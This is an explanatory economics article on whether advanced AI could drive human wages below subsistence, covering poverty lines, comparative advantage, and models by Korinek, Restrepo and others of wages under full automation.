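# When human wages fall below subsistence under advanced automation

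## What does it mean for wages to fall below subsistence?

Wages are below subsistence when a full day's work pays less than it costs to live for a day. Suppose food, shelter, fuel and clothing cost a person $3 a day, and the best offer from any employer is $2 a day. This person can easily get a job, but after a year of working every day will have earned $365 less than it costs to stay alive. Something other than wages, such as savings, relatives, a plot of land or a government payment, must make up the difference.

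Early nineteenth-century economists such as David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus thought that ordinary workers' pay stayed close to the subsistence line. Many people did live near it. Moatsos estimates in *Global extreme poverty* that more than half of the world's population was in extreme poverty for 135 years after 1820. Rising pay has since made the line seem remote in rich countries, but the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has revived the question of whether pay could fall below it. AGI here means technology that can do every job a human can, given enough computing power. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, has argued that AGI could push human pay below the cost of staying alive.

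### What subsistence costs

Subsistence is the cheapest set of goods (food, shelter, fuel, clothing) that keeps a person alive and able to work. Several organizations and scholars have estimated the cost of subsistence or something close to it, and their figures differ because the estimates serve different purposes.

The best-known figure is the extreme poverty line, which the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised to $3.00 per person per day. The line is in international dollars at 2021 prices, which are adjusted for the cost of living so that $3 buys roughly the same quantity of goods in every country. The Bank took the median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries (Burkina Faso's, at $3.04) and rounded it, rather than directly pricing what a person needs to survive. Most of those national lines add the cost of a typical local diet to an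 allowance for other needs.

According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, 811 million people live below the $3-a-day poverty line in 2026. Since those people are alive, $3 a day cannot be the point at which a person starves. It is still very low. Mahler (2026) calls it an austere definition of poverty in *Past, Present, and Future*, and rich countries set their own lines about ten times higher (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025).

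A second figure, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Bank, is the lowest cost, at local prices, of a diet that meets nutritional guidelines. According to the World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?*, that cost averaged $4.28 a day in 2025, and about 2.7 billion people could not afford it. A healthy diet alone seems to cost more than the entire extreme poverty line, though people can survive for a long time on food that does not keep them healthy. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different years' prices.

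The economic historian Robert Allen compares wages across countries and centuries using a "bare bones" basket, which is the measure closest to subsistence in the strict sense. *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen 2013) lists what the basket holds for one person for a year: 170 kg of oatmeal or whatever grain is cheapest locally, 20 kg of beans or peas, 5 kg of meat, 3 kg of butter or oil, three metres of cloth, and a little soap, lighting and fuel. The food provides 2,100 calories a day. Allen prices four baskets for a family, adds 5 percent for rent, and divides a laborer's yearly earnings by the total. A result of 1 means the wage just keeps the family at subsistence.

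By this yardstick, a worker who struggles to make ends meet can still earn well above subsistence. Allen gives the example of a gardener in Ealing, near London, in the 1790s, who complained that he could not make ends meet. His family did spend slightly more than it earned, but its diet included wheat bread, meat, cheese and beer, and Allen estimates that the man earned about four times subsistence. Although he was poor by his neighbors' standards, he was well off compared with a laborer in Delhi or Florence.

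Allen later tried to derive the minimum directly from nutritional needs. In *Absolute Poverty* (2017), he uses linear programming to find the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient on a list. When he required only 1,700 calories a day, the cheapest diet in eight of his twenty countries was pure vegetable oil, on which no population could survive. Adding requirements for protein, fat, iron and several vitamins produced a more recognizable diet of mostly grain, with some vegetables and a little fish or milk. After he added clothing, fuel and three square metres of housing, the resulting line was on average about 40 percent above the World Bank's line of the time in developing countries.

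The American Economic Association reports that Martin Ravallion, who helped develop the Bank's poverty line, called the proposal a "step backwards in measuring global poverty". He objected that economists had long ago dismissed such frugal diets as a guide to how people eat. That is a fair complaint about a statistic meant to describe the poor, but it matters less here because the question is what a person could live on if they had no choice.

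### Why competitive pay follows the marginal product

An employer decides whether to hire by comparing the wage with what the worker would add to output, not with what the worker needs to live on. Suppose nine workers at a bakery produce $900 of bread a day, after the cost of flour, and a tenth would raise that to $960. The extra $60 is the marginal product of labor, the additional output from one more unit of work. At a wage of $50 a day, the owner gains by hiring the tenth worker. Rival bakeries in the same position would gain too, so they bid against one another and the wage rises. At $70, the owner would lose $10 a day on the tenth worker, so no bakery makes the offer. The wage settles at what the last worker adds.

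If the ten workers are equally good at the job, each is paid $60, even though they produce an average of $96, because the owner would be only $60 worse off without any one of them. An economy can therefore produce a lot per person and still pay low wages when an additional worker adds little.

The reasoning assumes a competitive labor market. A single employer in an isolated town can pay less than the marginal product, and a union or a legal minimum wage can sometimes secure more than a competitive market would. But competition among employers raises wages only as high as the marginal product. If the tenth baker added $2 of bread a day, the competitive wage would be $2 a day.

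### The old floor under wages, and why machines remove it

In the Malthusian account, population changes keep wages from falling indefinitely. When wages fall below subsistence, more people die and fewer have children. With fewer workers on the same farmland, the marginal product of labor (what one more worker adds to the harvest) rises, and wages rise with it until they again cover the cost of living. The process also works in reverse, with good wages leading to larger families, more workers and lower pay.

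This was a floor for the workforce over generations, and it did not protect the people whose deaths restored the balance. It also did not hold pay at the same level everywhere. Allen finds that between 1700 and 1760 building laborers in London earned about three times subsistence, while those in northern Italy earned just enough to reach it. Italian pay then fell below subsistence and stayed low until 1850. Families may have survived partly because wives and children also earned wages, which Allen's ratio does not count. Still, the recovery Malthus predicted could evidently be very slow.

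This adjustment, whether slow or fast, depended on every available worker needing to eat. A machine needs electricity, repairs and eventual replacement, which may cost less than a person's subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that the cost of doing a job by machine limits what a person can earn for it. If a machine does a day's human work for $2, no employer with access to the machine will pay a person $3.

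If the population then shrinks, as in Malthus's account, firms replace the lost workers with more machines at $2 a day. The remaining workers are no scarcer to employers, so their pay does not recover. If the machine's cost later drops to $1, the most they can be paid drops too.

Korinek and Juelfs define labor as economically redundant when the machines that can replace it cost less than human subsistence. To show how quickly this could happen, they imagine a machine that costs $1 billion and does work a person could do on a subsistence budget of $1,000. If the machine's cost halves every two years, it falls below $1,000 in about 40 years. The starting figures are only illustrative, and the assumption of steady halving comes from the history of computer chips.

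Wages can also fall below subsistence while people are still indispensable. Korinek and Juelfs give the example of an economy in which someone has to switch on the machines every morning. Production would stop without that worker, but one or two people are enough, and everyone else competes for work that adds less than it costs to live. This weaker kind of redundancy depends on how many people are looking for work as well as on technology. If some of them could afford to stop looking, the marginal product of the rest might rise back above subsistence.

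### Jobs, wages, shares and incomes

Arguments about AI and work often treat unemployment, low pay, a smaller share for workers and poverty as one misfortune. They can occur separately.

A person can have a job as long as someone will hire them at some wage. Economists have long criticized the idea that the amount of work is fixed, since lower wages make it worthwhile to create new jobs. Korinek and Juelfs accept this criticism and cite research by David Autor and colleagues, who found that 63.5 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. They worry that the new jobs would not pay enough to live on, which could be true even if unemployment were low.

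The real wage is the amount of goods that an hour or day of work buys. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to pay for work, and it can shrink while real wages grow. If national income rises from $100 billion to $300 billion and total pay from $60 billion to $90 billion, with prices and the number of workers unchanged, the labor share halves from 60 to 30 percent, yet workers can buy 50 percent more. Korinek and Juelfs note that labor's share has been falling in most countries in recent decades, but this alone is weak evidence about whether anyone's pay is approaching subsistence. More relevantly, they observe that real wages have stagnated or declined for large groups of less-educated American workers, in good part because of automation. Those wages are still far above the cost of Allen's basket.

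Total income is a person's wages plus everything they receive without working, such as rent from land, returns on shares, a pension, help from family and public benefits. Korinek and Juelfs write consumption as *c* = *wℓ* + *T*, where *w* is the pay for full-time work, *ℓ* is the fraction of full time worked and *T* is all other income. If subsistence costs *c*₀, a person can survive as long as *w* + *T* is at least *c*₀. If subsistence costs $3 a day and a full day's work pays $2, someone with no other income dies, while someone who gets $1.50 a day from a small plot of land survives but has to keep working. Someone with $60 a day from investments lives well and would probably not bother to work for $2.

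All three face the same wage. Wages below subsistence can therefore occur alongside mass starvation or general comfort, depending on *T*, and much of Korinek and Juelfs's paper concerns how a society might provide *T*. The same distinction applies to the poverty figures above. Most surveys of very poor people record what households consume, including food they grow themselves, so the 811 million people under $3 a day have very low consumption, whatever their wages.

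### Why cheap software does not make a wage livable

Real wages need not fall when money wages do, because AI could also lower many prices. Korinek and Juelfs state that labor becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence, which depends on the prices of the goods in the subsistence basket. For example, a worker's pay might drop from $100 a day to $20 while software that used to cost $10 a day becomes free. If food and rent still cost $30 a day, the worker is $10 a day short of subsistence despite the free software.

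Housing is the hardest expense to avoid in rich countries. Allen's minimum of three square metres per person would be illegal overcrowding in many of them, yet renting that space in the United States in 2011 cost $1.76 a day, almost as much as the World Bank's $1.90 poverty line for all of a person's needs. His American rents come from large cities, so they overstate rents in small towns. Rent takes half or more of his minimum budget in the United States, Britain and France, but 5 to 10 percent in developing countries, where food takes about two-thirds.

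Machines might eventually make food and housing cheaper as well, by lowering the cost of farming and building. Korinek and Juelfs still expect wages to fall faster than these prices if machines keep improving relative to people at turning energy and raw materials into output, but this is a conjecture about technology that does not yet exist. So far, food has become more expensive. The cost of a healthy diet in high-income economies rose by 47.9 percent between 2017 and 2025, according to World Bank and FAO estimates. A healthy diet is cheapest in North America, at $3.02 a day, and a worker there whose pay was collapsing would probably be unable to pay rent well before being unable to buy groceries.

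## What does comparative advantage guarantee a worker?

Economists who doubt that machines could make human work worthless usually appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. When two producers' relative skills differ, each has a comparative advantage in something, even if one of them is worse at every job. Paul Samuelson chose this principle when asked for a law of economics that was both true and non-trivial, according to Ruffin's history of its discovery.

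David Ricardo gave the classic example of comparative advantage in 1817, in his chapter *On Foreign Trade*. England needs the labor of 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same amount of cloth and 80 for the same amount of wine. Although Portugal is better at both, it gains by making wine and buying its cloth from England. If that cloth is exchanged for that wine, Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets its wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120.

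Comparative advantage also applies to people and machines. It determines which jobs each should do, but not what those jobs will pay.

### A cook and a machine

Suppose an hour of machine time can produce 100 meals or 1,000 reports, while an hour of human work can produce 1 meal or 2 reports. The machine is 100 times better at cooking and 500 times better at writing reports. In the time the machine takes to cook a meal, it could write 10 reports. The human could write only 2 reports in the time they take to cook a meal, so the human should cook.

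If there are enough machines to make both goods, a meal sells for 10 reports. At a higher price, every machine owner would make only meals, and at a lower price, only reports.

The cook gains from this trade because a meal now sells for 10 reports, whereas someone working alone has to give up a meal to write 2. But an hour of cooking still earns only 1 meal. If food, rent and other necessities cost the equivalent of 12 meals a day, a cook who works ten hours a day falls 2 meals short, even though Ricardo's principle holds exactly. More machines, or machines ten times as productive at both jobs, would make the economy far richer, but the cook would still earn 1 meal an hour.

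The outcome is very different if the machine's relative strengths are reversed, so that an hour of machine time produces 1,000 meals or 100 reports. The human now has a comparative advantage in reports. Each report sells for 10 meals, so an hour of human work, which produces two reports, earns 20 meals. Ten hours earn 200 meals, when subsistence costs 12. The human has the same skills and a comparative advantage in both cases, but lives well in the second because machines have made necessities cheap relative to what the human sells.

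### The guarantee is only as good as the fallback

Comparative advantage guarantees that trading with machines will not leave a person or group with less than their fallback income, which is what they could produce without that trade, using only resources they hold. This is because trade is voluntary, so nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off than refusing it.

For a family with its own farm, tools and seed, the guarantee may be enough to live on. A city tenant who owns no land and works with an employer's equipment can produce almost nothing alone. They would be better off accepting nearly any wage than refusing it, so the guarantee is worth very little to them.

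Humanity as a whole has a much better fallback than an individual worker does, because people could in principle ignore the machines and go on trading with one another as they do now. This supports the optimists, but a group can keep its total income while some of its members lose theirs. For example, a landowner may earn more by leasing a field to a data center than by hiring farmhands, and the farmhands cannot make the landowner refuse.

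The blog post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (Sherrinford, 2024) argues that comparative advantage guarantees traders will be no worse off than if left alone only if they own themselves and can keep what they have. Horses could not opt out of working for people, so the guarantee did not cover them when cars arrived. Similarly, if an English dictator conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for the Portuguese to make wine, but they would get only what the dictator chose to give them. People in a market economy have legal rights that horses lacked, but those rights protect whatever property a person has, and some people may have none.

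Ricardo's argument also depended on capital staying in its home country. He thought English investors kept their money at home because they distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving their own country. If capital moved freely, he wrote, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off with the wine and the cloth both made in Portugal. He supposed that English labor would move there too, but a cloth worker who stayed behind would have no loom to work at.

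Investors today can move their money from equipment that people use to equipment that replaces them. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, compares the two kinds of investment. A large data center for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and, once built, employs between 50 and 150 people. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman argues that data centers have so far displaced other investment. The people who would have held those jobs may still find work, but with less equipment, which usually means a lower marginal product and therefore lower pay.

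### How a trading partner's progress can lower pay

Most people already trade with others and earn far more than they could alone. A guarantee of only what they could earn alone would let them lose all of that difference. *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004) shows how this could happen to a whole country.

Samuelson's example has 100 American workers, 1,000 Chinese workers and two goods. An American can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make only 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, so he measures a country's real income as the square root of the product of the two quantities. Without trade, the Americans make 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, for a real income of 50, or 0.5 per person. With trade, each country specializes and the Americans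 end up with 100 units of each good, which doubles their real income to 100, or 1.0 per person.

Then Chinese workers become 16 times as productive at good 1, the American export. Making a unit of good 2 now means giving up 4 units of good 1 in both countries, so neither gains from trade. American real income falls back to 0.5 per person and stays there, although American workers are as productive as before. They all still have jobs, because in this model wages fall until everyone finds work.

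A country can lose in this way even when trade continues. In a milder version with three goods, China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries had been making. Trade increases, but the United States loses about 21 percent of its real income.

Progress abroad can also be good for Americans. If Chinese workers instead become four times as productive at good 2, which the Americans import, American real income rises from 1.0 to 2.0 per person. Foreign progress helps a country when it makes its imports cheaper and can hurt it when it makes its exports cheaper. AGI would do both, since by definition it can make what people sell as well as what they buy. We cannot tell from the principle of comparative advantage which effect would be larger.

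In Samuelson's two-good example, American income cannot fall below 0.5 because workers can produce with nothing but their own labor. Real workers also need land and equipment. In Samuelson's view, American janitors and house helpers earned high pay partly because American workers once had nearly exclusive access to the country's superior capital and know-how. After the Second World War, these spread abroad, and lower-paid Americans faced the kind of competition that mass immigration would have brought. Samuelson did not conclude that tariffs were the answer, but he objected to economists who reassure the losers that the winners could compensate them, when there is no evidence that anyone has done so or will.

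### The argument from scarce compute

This does not mean that wages must fall to the fallback level. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people might earn good pay even if AI were better at every job. He reasons that AI needs compute, or computing capacity, which will always be limited, and that human brains and muscles use none.

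In Smith's example, a unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine, so the human sees the patient. In a society that AI had made enormously rich, patients might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

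Smith argues that comparative advantage will still matter however cheap and abundant compute becomes. He reasons that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so diverting AI from its best uses means giving up more.

I think this reply overlooks how firms would respond to a high price for compute.

As long as a unit of compute earns more than it costs to supply, firms profit by building more. They use it for the $2,000 jobs first, then for less valuable ones, and the price of compute falls toward the cost of supplying another unit. Suppose that cost is $100. An AI can then provide $1,000 worth of medical care for $100, so a human doctor who provides $200 worth can charge no more than $20. Growing wealth can delay this outcome but cannot prevent it unless something stops firms from adding compute.

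Limits on compute might protect wages. Smith cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that compute has bottlenecks. A May 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib adds that chips are approaching physical limits, with room for roughly a 140-fold increase in density before transistors reach the width of an atom. But a limit on density protects wages only weakly, because firms can also build more chips and write more efficient software. The essay also reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. It concedes that very cheap compute would lower the floor under wages, citing a model by Pascual Restrepo in which pay converges to the cost of the compute that could replace a worker.

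In his 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses that his argument was always conditional. Good jobs for everyone are possible if some constraint applies to AI and not to people. Energy and land don't meet this condition, because people need them too, and the owners of AI could bid up their price until others could not afford food. He therefore favors some legal limit on the energy and land that data centers use. This makes his view much closer to his critics' than the title suggests, since a livable wage would depend on a physical bottleneck or a law in addition to comparative advantage.

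### Prices adjust, and the wage is one of them

Hendrickson (2026) focuses more on prices in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*. An employer gives a task to a person when *w/L* < *c/A*, where *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is how much of the task a person does in an hour, *c* is the price of a unit of compute and *A* is how much of the task that unit can do. If AI improves at everything, *A* rises, and at the original prices people could lose every task. Employers then want more compute and less labor, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again cheaper for some tasks.

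Suppose machine time costs $200 an hour, a machine-made meal costs $2, and a person who cooks one meal an hour can get work for just under $2 an hour. If machines become ten times as productive while the price of machine time stays the same, a meal costs 20 cents, and the cook keeps the job by accepting just under 20 cents an hour. An hour's pay still buys about one meal, but it buys much less of anything whose price has not fallen. For a cook who works ten hours a day, a room at $5 a day used to take a quarter of a day's pay and now costs more than twice a day's pay.

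The cook stays employed because the wage falls, and the inequality allows it to fall below subsistence. Hendrickson grants that comparative advantage would be little comfort if it left everyone with a bare subsistence income. He answers that the number of tasks is not fixed, because a richer economy divides work more finely and invents new goods, and cheap labor gives firms a reason to find new uses for people.

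New tasks have created work for people many times. But if AI can do a new task as soon as someone invents it, a person gets the work only by being cheaper than the AI, as with existing tasks. The incentive to invent jobs for people also grows as their pay falls, so it may not be strong enough until pay is already too low to live on.

Critics of these arguments often point out that AI systems are easy to copy. Simon Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI* (2025) takes issue with an interactive website by Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind. The site divides work between ten humans and ten AIs, and Lermen objects that the number of AIs would not stay at ten. He also notes that people need a minimum of food and space, which their work might not pay for. (Krier, by Lermen's account, does not believe that comparative advantage alone will make AI turn out well.)

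Hendrickson objects to the copying argument because each new agent needs compute, so making more agents raises the price of compute. This is right as long as the supply of compute responds slowly to higher prices. Steven Byrnes, discussing his essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), compares AGIs to a growing human population. More people buy more of nearly everything, but they also make more of it, and experience and research bring costs down. If AGIs can build chip factories and power plants, a high price for compute would encourage them to build more, and the added supply would keep the price from staying high.

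### What past competition can tell us

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025) offers historical evidence for optimism. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and communications have exposed ordinary workers to competition from many millions more people, including many who were better than them at everything. Low-skilled workers still became much richer by specializing and trading with more capable people. Tabarrok adds that labor has received 50 to 60 percent of output for at least 200 years, even though most of the work people did in 1800 has been automated.

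The new competitors in that history were human, however. They took years to raise, and each had to earn enough to eat. AGI might face neither limit. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that comparative advantage could guarantee a person work without guaranteeing enough food, and Tabarrok accepts in the essay that higher wages are not certain. In a follow-up, *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to readers who asked why people should fare better than horses did. He argues in part that people can use new technology and own the AIs. Owning AIs would raise a person's income, but through profits, which also go to owners who do no work.

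Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, bases his argument on what people choose to buy. When automation makes one thing cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, and for the past century much of that money has gone to services that employ many people. He accepts that a perfect substitute for human labor would replace it completely if it were cheaper, but doubts that AI will be one, since customers may still want a human therapist or musician.

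Albrecht illustrates how hard it would be for the demand for labor to vanish by supposing that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy. If at least 30 percent of spending on the rest pays for human work, labor still receives at least 4.5 percent of total income. He presents this as a lower bound and notes that a small share of a much larger economy could still be a lot of money. But if labor receives 60 percent of income today, output would need to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay at its current level at a 4.5 percent share.

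## What would set human pay if machines could do every job?

Comparative advantage does not determine what people would earn when they work alongside machines. Pascual Restrepo, an economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, models an economy that has AGI and keeps adding compute in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In this model, a person earns no more than the value of the compute needed to replace them. Total pay ends up at least as high as in an economy without AI, but labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo's critics mostly question what else such an economy would need and which starting wage to use for comparison.

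### The price of replacing a person

In the model, people and computers can both do each kind of work, and only the total amount matters:

work done = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *L* is the number of people doing the work, *Q* is the compute assigned to it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one person. AGI means that *α* is finite for every kind of work, though it may be too high for automation to be profitable.

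Restrepo covers physical work by counting energy as part of compute and letting computers control machinery. He treats the human touch as something that enough compute can replace. An AI therapist might need a lot of compute to make up for not being human, but he doubts that many patients would insist on a person if they could have a tireless team of world experts instead.

Suppose an economy of 100 people needs paperwork and repairs, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. Doubling both doubles output, while doubling only one raises it by about 41 percent. Without computers, output is highest with 50 people on each task. Output is then 50, and each person earns 0.5.

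Now the economy gains 10,000 units of compute. Replacing a person takes 1 unit in paperwork and 4 in repairs, so people save the most compute by doing repairs. If all 100 do repairs, they contribute as much as another 400 units of compute, for a total equivalent to 10,400. Output is highest when half of this total goes to each task. That yields 5,200 units of paperwork and 1,300 of repairs, so output, the square root of their product, is 2,600.

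Each unit of compute therefore adds 0.25 to output, and a person who replaces 4 units earns 1. Pay has doubled, but total wages of 100 are under 4 percent of output, and the other 2,500 goes to the owners of compute.

With a million units of compute, output would be about 250,000 and the wage would still be 1. The price of compute stops falling at 0.25 because compute can do both tasks, so doubling the amount of compute almost doubles output. This result is more hopeful than the earlier argument that firms would add compute until its price fell to the cost of supply, but it holds only if nothing else runs short.

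Better software can lower the wage, but only if it makes the two tasks more alike in how much compute it takes to replace a person. If it halves the compute needed for both, each unit of compute becomes twice as valuable and a person replaces half as many units, so the wage stays at 1. If it instead cuts the compute needed to replace a repairer to 1 unit, the same as for paperwork, the wage drops to 0.5, which is what people could earn without any machines. As in Ricardo's account of trade, people's gain from the machines comes from differences in relative skill.

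### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Possible examples he gives include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it stay within bounds. For this group he suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

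Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. The number of people is fixed, so if the economy needs ever more of some task, compute has to supply it. If the task instead becomes ever more valuable, its value eventually exceeds the cost of the compute that could do it, and firms automate it. Repairs in the example are the second case. If people did all the repairs and compute did all the paperwork, each added unit of compute would raise the value of one more repair, until firms used some of the compute for repairs.

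In this model, people may keep some supplementary work because it pays too little to be worth automating, but the cap still applies to their pay. Suppose that matching an hour of a singer's work takes 20 units of compute at 0.25 each, for a total of 5. If audiences value another hour at 3, the singer earns 3 and nobody automates the job. If audiences become richer and value it at 6, the singer can charge no more than 5, because a machine can supply the hour at that price.

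The cap would not apply to work that no amount of compute can replace. In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. They add that growth could continue without automating such work. Athletes' pay would then depend on the share of income that people chose to spend on sport as they grew richer.

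*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is human checking of AI systems' work, and warns that unchecked work can look useful while doing damage. If only people could do this checking, firms could not automate it, and checkers' pay could rise along with output. But Restrepo's definition of AGI rules this out, because a machine that can do every job can also check the work.

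### Why total pay does not fall in the model

Restrepo proves that total wages cannot be lower than they would be without AGI. He imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before. If the group is a fraction *n* of the workforce, it produces *n* times the old total wage, because output in his model scales with the number of people. The rest of the economy loses what the group was adding, which is *n* times the new total wage. A competitive economy already uses its people and compute to produce as much as possible, so the move cannot raise output, and the new total wage must be at least as high as the old one.

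In the example, ten people who left for such a zone would put five on each task and produce 5. They earn 10 where they are, so they stay. If the wage outside the zone fell to 0.3, they would gain by leaving, and employers would have to raise pay to keep them. The option to leave supports wages even if nobody builds the zone, as long as people could build it.

The proof covers only total pay, so some groups can still lose. Suppose 50 of the 100 people can only do paperwork and the other 50 can only do repairs. Without machines, everyone earns 0.5. With 10,000 units of compute, repairers earn 1 and clerks earn 0.25. Total pay rises from 50 to 62.5, but if subsistence costs 0.4, the clerks can no longer live on their wages.

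Moving to a zone without AGI would not help the clerks, because they need repairers, who now earn 1 elsewhere. Their best option is to have one repairer for every four clerks. Each such group produces 2, and after paying the repairer 1, the clerks have 0.25 each, which is what they already earn.

The proof also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If production needs land as well, people in the zone must compete for it with firms that use AGI, and they may be unable to afford enough to live as before. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labor.

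That second reply is about income rather than wages, and people who own no land receive none of the rent. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that only labor and compute matter. Rare earth minerals, for example, might limit growth however capable AI becomes. They write that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as human work.

They also raise a political objection. The owners of AI could become so much wealthier than everyone else that they dominate politics. Workers might then no longer receive their marginal products, and people might lose the option of leaving for a zone without AGI.

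### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How workers fare along the way depends on whether compute or know-how is in short supply. If the methods for automating both tasks exist from the start and compute arrives slowly, the example goes through these stages:

| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |

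The first 100 units of compute take over the paperwork while people move to repairs. From 100 to 400 units, people do all the repairs, and their pay rises because more paperwork makes each repair more valuable. Beyond 400 units, compute does some repairs as well, and their pay stops rising.

In a model with more tasks and several kinds of skill, Restrepo finds that a group's pay gradually falls while compute takes over one of its tasks, then recovers once the workers have moved to other tasks. Total wages rise throughout.

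Wages change more abruptly if compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for someone to work out how to use it. Suppose the economy already has 10,000 units of compute but can automate only paperwork. The 100 people do all the repairs, output is 1,000 and the wage is 5. Then an inventor finds a way for 4 units of compute to do one person's repair work. Output rises to 2,600 and the wage drops to 1. Total pay falls from 500 to 100, while compute owners' income rises from 500 to 2,500.

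The wage of 1 is still twice what people would earn without any machines, so this crash is consistent with Restrepo's proof, which compares the AGI economy with one in which no computer does any work. The proof does not compare AGI wages with today's, which already benefit from a lot of automation. This is its most important gap for anyone asking whether their current pay could collapse. Thompson and colleagues object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not help workers. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson which found that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

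Real economies would probably combine the two paths, and the evidence on which will dominate is mixed. Some of it suggests that compute will be the constraint. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers, including AI chips, could together perform about 10²¹. By those figures, which rest on data from early 2023, the computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They also cite a study estimating that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that computer vision could already do.

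Software has improved much faster than chips. According to the same discussants, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as training them with 22,000 times the compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. Better algorithms can also make a task affordable quite suddenly.

One of the discussants' own examples shows how suddenly AI can improve. They suggested that matching people on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, might take vastly more compute, because the best AI score in August 2025 was 16 percent and the average person scored 62. Later that year the test's organizers, ARC Prize (2025), reported 37.6 percent for the best commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in December 2026 with programs that can run offline. Solving puzzles is not a job, but similar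 progress in paid work would look more like the abrupt path.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the same transition but let the supply of machines depend on how much people invest. They divide work into small tasks that require different amounts of compute. Technology automates those that need the least compute first. Once a task is automated, a unit of capital (machines, buildings and computers) does it as well as a unit of labor. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one limits how much the others add to output.

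Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the tasks only people can do more valuable. It also crowds displaced workers into the remaining tasks, which makes each worker's contribution less valuable. Investment pushes wages up because adding machines to the automated tasks makes human work relatively scarce.

Once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches capital's share of all capital and labor, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns. If there are 10 units of capital for each unit of labor, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent. In one illustration with this ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. A long period of rising pay is therefore weak evidence that pay will keep rising.

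Korinek and Suh first consider an economy in which there are always some tasks that machines cannot do. With the values they use in their simulations, wages grow by 2 percent a year in the long run if the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year. Wage growth is fastest, at 18 percent a year, when the human share shrinks by 9 percent a year. Automation faster than this slows wage growth, to only 6 percent a year when the human share shrinks by 15 percent. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

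If machines can eventually do every job, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. In simulations where full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. The simulations' starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4, which falls by almost two-thirds to 0.5. A worker who started at several times subsistence could still live on wages alone, but one who started near subsistence could not.

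The final wage of 0.5 is the same as if machines could do nothing. The same result holds in the version of Restrepo's example in which replacing a person takes the same compute in both tasks. The two models seem contradictory because Korinek and Suh describe a fall from the high wages of partial automation, while Restrepo compares the end state with an economy that never automated.

Wages can recover from a collapse if machines still can't do some tasks. In a scenario where AI automates many tasks quickly and then slows down, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has made labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that limits automation to keep wages growing. This works and reduces output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually loses nearly all the output it could have had.

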